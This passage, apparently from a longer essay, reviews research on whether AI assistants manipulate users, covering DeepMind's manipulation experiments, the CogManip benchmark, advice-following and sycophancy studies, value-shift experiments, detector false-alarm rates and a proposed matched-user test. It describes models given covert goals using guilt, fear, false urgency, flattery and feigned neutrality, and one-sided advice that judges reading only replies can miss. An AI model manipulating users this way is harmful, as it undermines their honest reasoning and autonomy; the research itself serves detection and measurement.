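Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers define manipulation as influencing someone by deliberately bypassing or weakening their capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. This is mainly a bypassing account, though it also includes Noggle's idea of a faulty mental state.

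Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary investment between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. A third read information cards. The others discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, such as winning support for the policy. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in half of these conversations. In the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

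The evaluation measures manipulative behaviour separately from success in changing people. To measure behaviour, another language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

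The researchers measured success by changes in belief and by whether people then acted on them, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

Gemini used at least one tactic in 30.3 per cent of its replies when told to, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the goal. But using more tactics seldom made it more effective. On public policy, both versions changed people more than the cards did on three of the four measures, and there was no detectable difference between the two versions. In finance, telling the model to manipulate helped only to strengthen beliefs people already leaned towards. The model did worst on health, where the version with only a goal strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did.

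Participants tended to change less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned others or cast doubt on the participants' surroundings. These are only correlations, and a model might appeal to fear because its other arguments are failing. The results for participants in India also differed from those for participants in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

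Leaving out information is not one of the eight tactics, so the one-sided dialogue would score zero for manipulative behaviour. The measure of success would also miss much of the dialogue's effect, because the cards were one-sided too. The experiments therefore show what a conversation adds to slanted information, not the effect of the slant itself. The cards were unusually effective in the health experiments, which may partly explain why the model seemed weak there.

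On the hidden-influence account, all of these conversations with Gemini would count as attempted manipulation, even those where it used none of the eight tactics, because the goal was covert.

### The CogManip benchmark

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Maya's situation, since a fifth of its 1,000 scenarios concern "life planning". It tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5.4. In every scenario, each model held a four-turn conversation with GPT-4o, which played the user. GPT-4o also rated each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, for a maximum score of 150.

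Some of these strategies distort information, such as inventing facts or claiming false authority. Others work on emotions, through excessive flattery, false urgency or emotional blackmail. The rest hide what the model is doing. In "strategic sandbagging", for example, a model pretends to be neutral while filtering out alternatives. The benchmark defines manipulation as covert influence that interferes with or bypasses deliberation, so it combines the hidden-influence and bypassing accounts. In practice, it adds up a cluster of features.

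Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 each averaged more than 30 points. Life planning was one of three categories in which the average across all models exceeded 26.5 and the models used more than five strategies per conversation. The most common strategies were flattery and false empathy, pretending to share the user's goals, and sandbagging.

These scores are better for comparing models under the same conditions than for estimating what happens to real users. Yue and colleagues gave each model a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, and told it never to mention the goal, so the scores don't show how often models manipulate people unprompted. They also told the judge not to give zeros lightly, and told the simulated users that they had a 30 to 60 per cent chance of wavering when the AI targeted a weakness.

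Even the comparison depends on the judge. Yue and colleagues asked 14 people to rate 1,680 of the conversations. Adjusted for how generously each person scored, their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.459, so the judge's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human ratings.

This benchmark can detect true but one-sided advice, because such advice counts as sandbagging. However, the judge could read the model's written reasoning as well as its replies. Someone checking Maya's conversation might have only the replies, which look neutral when sandbagging works.

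The sandbagging results were also odd. The judge rated how far each user kept an independent judgement, and higher total manipulation scores were associated with much less independence, but higher sandbagging scores were associated with slightly more. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and complete and to respect the user's autonomy, its sandbagging score went up. The judge may have mistaken careful neutrality for feigned neutrality. Or selective advice may steer people who still appear independent, in which case the independence rating misses the kind of influence that is hardest to notice.

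### Do people follow personal advice, and does it help?

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Unlike the two evaluations above, the trial followed people who had asked for advice about their own lives. The researchers randomly assigned 2,302 people to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a problem with their health, career or relationships, or about their hobbies.

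Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of those who had discussed hobbies. More than 60 per cent followed advice even when another model rated it high-stakes. Giving GPT-4o personal information about the participant raised the rate from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent.

The advice had no more lasting benefit for well-being than a chat about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on mood, health and well-being into one score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. People who were ready to make changes may have been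 more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

People follow good advice too, so following an AI's advice is not evidence of manipulation. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice when its justifications were bad.

The well-being scores would not show whether the advice changed anyone's view of their own good. If GPT-4o had persuaded someone to want less, that person's score might even have gone up.

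### Flattering advice

In the same trial, a general measure of how over-agreeable GPT-4o had been did not predict whether people followed its advice. When the researchers later looked at separate kinds of agreeableness, they found that flattery and validation-seeking were associated with following the advice more. They had not planned this analysis, so the finding is tentative and needs testing in later studies.

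*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) offers stronger evidence from experiments comparing an over-agreeable model with a less agreeable one. People who discussed a conflict with the over-agreeable model were less willing to try to repair it. They also trusted that model more, thought its answers were better and were more willing to use it again.

In that paper's exploratory analysis, the over-agreeable model mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and was less likely to consider that person's point of view. It therefore agreed with users partly by leaving out the other side. A search for flattering phrases would find the praise but miss this omission, which might do more to change what someone thinks of a friend.

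The tendency can be reduced. Researchers found that a model became more critical when they just told it to begin its answer with "wait a minute" (Stanford University, 2026). But a more critical assistant might still criticise only Maya's wish to continue and leave out the editor's request.

### Value judgements in real conversations

In the study of Claude conversations described earlier, Sharma and colleagues looked at ordinary use instead of giving a model a goal. They used language models to classify conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for "disempowerment", their term for distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions.

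This definition doesn't require intention or secrecy, so in principle it covers the unplanned drift. It uses the person's own values as the standard, which is hard to apply when the conversation may change those values. Researchers also can't see a person's authentic values in a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated the *potential* for disempowerment, such as a user repeatedly asking Claude to decide what is right.

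About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential for distorted beliefs, and fewer had severe potential for distorted value judgements. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software. In the conversations with potential for distorted value judgements, users mostly asked the AI to judge someone in their lives or their own behaviour, and they seldom disagreed with the answer.

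The researchers found no conversation in this sample in which someone's value judgement had actually become distorted. Their method could detect this only if the user expressed something like regret in the same conversation. Maya has no regrets, because she now judges by the view she acquired. We would therefore expect a count of zero whether changes like hers are common or rare.

One-sided advice could raise a conversation's rating, because the scheme counts biased information as moderate potential for distorted beliefs. But a classifier that reads only one conversation has no evidence that an editor exists unless somebody mentions her. It would also miss a pattern that emerges only over many evenings.

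The classifier's accuracy is also hard to judge. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. But a classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

### Has anyone measured views of one's own good?

None of the studies described so far, including those with hidden incentives and AI companions, measured whether a conversation changed people's beliefs about what makes their own lives go well.

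The nearest measure comes from Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner wants to stay. After each dilemma, participants rated how much they resembled people with various values. The researchers used these ratings to calculate how much weight each person gave to personal interests, such as success and new experiences, compared with social ones, such as tradition and caring for others. These weights are similar to those Maya gives to achievement and friendship.

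For the second dilemma, three groups discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the models to help people reason without recommending anything or promoting any value. A fourth group read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Compared with that group, people who had talked to a model shifted towards personal interests by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, mainly because they gave more weight to success and status. The difference had almost disappeared after the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

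This was not manipulation on the accounts that require an aim, because nobody was trying to change anyone's values. The result still shows that a conversation can change the weights people report without any argument for the change. How much participants liked or trusted the model did not predict how much their weights changed. But Rahman and colleagues asked about other people's dilemmas, and someone can briefly care more about success without concluding that it would make their own life better. The conversations also took a few minutes longer than reading the summary, and the extra time to think may explain part of the shift.

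Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found a longer-lasting effect when a chatbot did have an aim. In their study, 53 people rated how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9. The chatbot then argued for a stricter view of acts they had rated below 5 and a more lenient view of those they had rated above 5. On average, the ratings below 5 rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and those above 5 fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Both changes were still there two weeks later. Ratings did not change after neutral conversations.

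The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway when people rate something twice. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation for the change in ratings. They also infer that participants didn't notice the influence, because participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since people can like someone who is obviously trying to persuade them. A person can also judge nepotism less harshly without changing their mind about how to live.

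To study Maya's question, researchers would recruit people who face a real choice between two ways of living. Before and after talking to an assistant, participants could divide 100 points among things such as achievement, friendship and rest, according to how much each contributes to their own lives. The researchers would need to repeat the exercise months later, and once more after explaining how the assistant had chosen what to say.

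### Why most alarms would be false

Even if researchers agreed on a definition and built a good detector, most of the conversations it flagged could be innocent if manipulation is rare. For example, if 1 per cent of conversations are manipulative, and the detector catches 90 per cent of these but also flags 5 per cent of the innocent ones, about 85 per cent of the flagged conversations will be innocent.

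If 100 out of 10,000 conversations are manipulative, the detector catches 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 495. Only 90 of the 585 flagged conversations, or about 15 per cent, are manipulative. The table shows how this share depends on how common manipulation is.

| Manipulative conversations | Real cases flagged, per 10,000 | False alarms, per 10,000 | Share of flagged conversations that are real |
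|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 8% | 720 | 460 | 61% |

Catching every real case would raise the 15 per cent only to 17, while reducing false alarms from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would raise it to 48. Using the detector only where manipulation is more common would also help, and that may be in conversations about relationships rather than software.

False alarms also distort estimates of how common manipulation is. The detector flags 5.85 per cent of all conversations, nearly six times the true rate. Researchers can correct for this if they know the detector's error rates, but a small mistake in those rates can greatly change the estimate. If they believed the false-alarm rate was 5.5 per cent instead of 5, they would conclude that only 0.4 per cent of conversations were manipulative.

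Measuring a detector's false-alarm rate requires deciding which flagged conversations are not manipulative, and that depends on the disputed definition of manipulation. If a detector flags the one-sided dialogue, a researcher who thinks manipulation requires an emotional tactic will count a false alarm, while one who follows Breakey may count a correct detection.

### A test with matched users

One-sidedness is easier to test by comparing conversations than by reading one at a time. Researchers can simulate two users in exactly Maya's circumstances, with the same novel, lost friends, rejections and interested editor. The only difference is that one says, "I think I'm ready to stop," and the other says, "I think I want to keep going." The researchers run each conversation about 100 times and record which considerations the assistant mentions.

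Researchers need to list the considerations in advance, ideally with help from people on both sides of the question. If they list five points for stopping and five for continuing, they can score each user's conversations by taking the percentage of the points for stopping that the assistant mentioned and subtracting the percentage of the points for continuing that it mentioned. An assistant that mentions, on average, 90 per cent of the points for stopping and 30 per cent of those for continuing has an average score of 60. The table gives invented results for three assistants.

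| Assistant | Score with the user who leans towards stopping | Score with the user who leans towards continuing | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always favours stopping | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Agrees with everyone | 60 | −60 | 0 | 120 |

The average shows whether an assistant pushes everyone the same way, as an operator with an undisclosed purpose might want, and the difference shows whether it tells people what they seem ready to hear. Auditors who looked only at averages would judge the third assistant perfectly balanced, although it gives each user a one-sided case.

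The two users should differ only in their leaning. If one also sounds more exhausted, the assistant may have good reason to say more to her about rest. The assistant might reasonably give the two users different recommendations, but that hardly justifies telling only one of them about the editor. An assistant might also challenge whatever each user leans towards, which would make the difference negative. Such challenges may be useful to someone who is overconfident, but they are still one-sided.

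Counting mentions is not enough, because the models in *JANUS* kept nearly all the unfavourable facts but changed their order and wording. Researchers should also record how early each point comes and how much space it gets. They could test the assistant's timing by giving both users the same leaning and making only one of them distressed. To look for drift, they could simulate several months of conversations with each user and then compare the advice with the advice a new user gets.

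The next table shows what each method would probably find in the six dialogues.

| Dialogue | DeepMind's eight tactics | CogManip's 15 strategies | Disempowerment ratings | Matched users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Nothing | Perhaps a few points from a judge reluctant to give zeros | Little or nothing | No slant |
| One-sided | Nothing | Sandbagging, if the model's reasoning reveals it | Biased information, if the transcript mentions what is missing | A slant |
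| Ill-timed | Nothing, unless it appeals to fear | Nothing clear | Maya's vulnerability, but not necessarily any distortion | A difference, if one user is distressed |
| Openly pressing | Nothing, unless it adds guilt or urgency | Little, since repetition is not one of the strategies | Perhaps some pressure on her values | A slant, but not her tiredness |
| Undisclosed purpose | Nothing | Pretending to share her goals, if the model's reasoning reveals it | Little, unless the information is clearly biased | A slant towards the operator's products |
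| Unplanned drift | Nothing | Little, in only four turns | Little, in any single conversation | A difference, if the users have a long history |

A company can run a matched-user test before releasing an assistant, without exposing real people to manipulation or needing access to the model's reasoning. The test does not show whether anyone intended the slant or whether it changed anyone's mind. Maya could try a rough version herself by turning off the assistant's memory and asking about her novel twice in separate conversations, once sounding doubtful and once sounding keen. If only the second reply mentions the editor, the assistant may be choosing what to tell her based on how keen she sounds.
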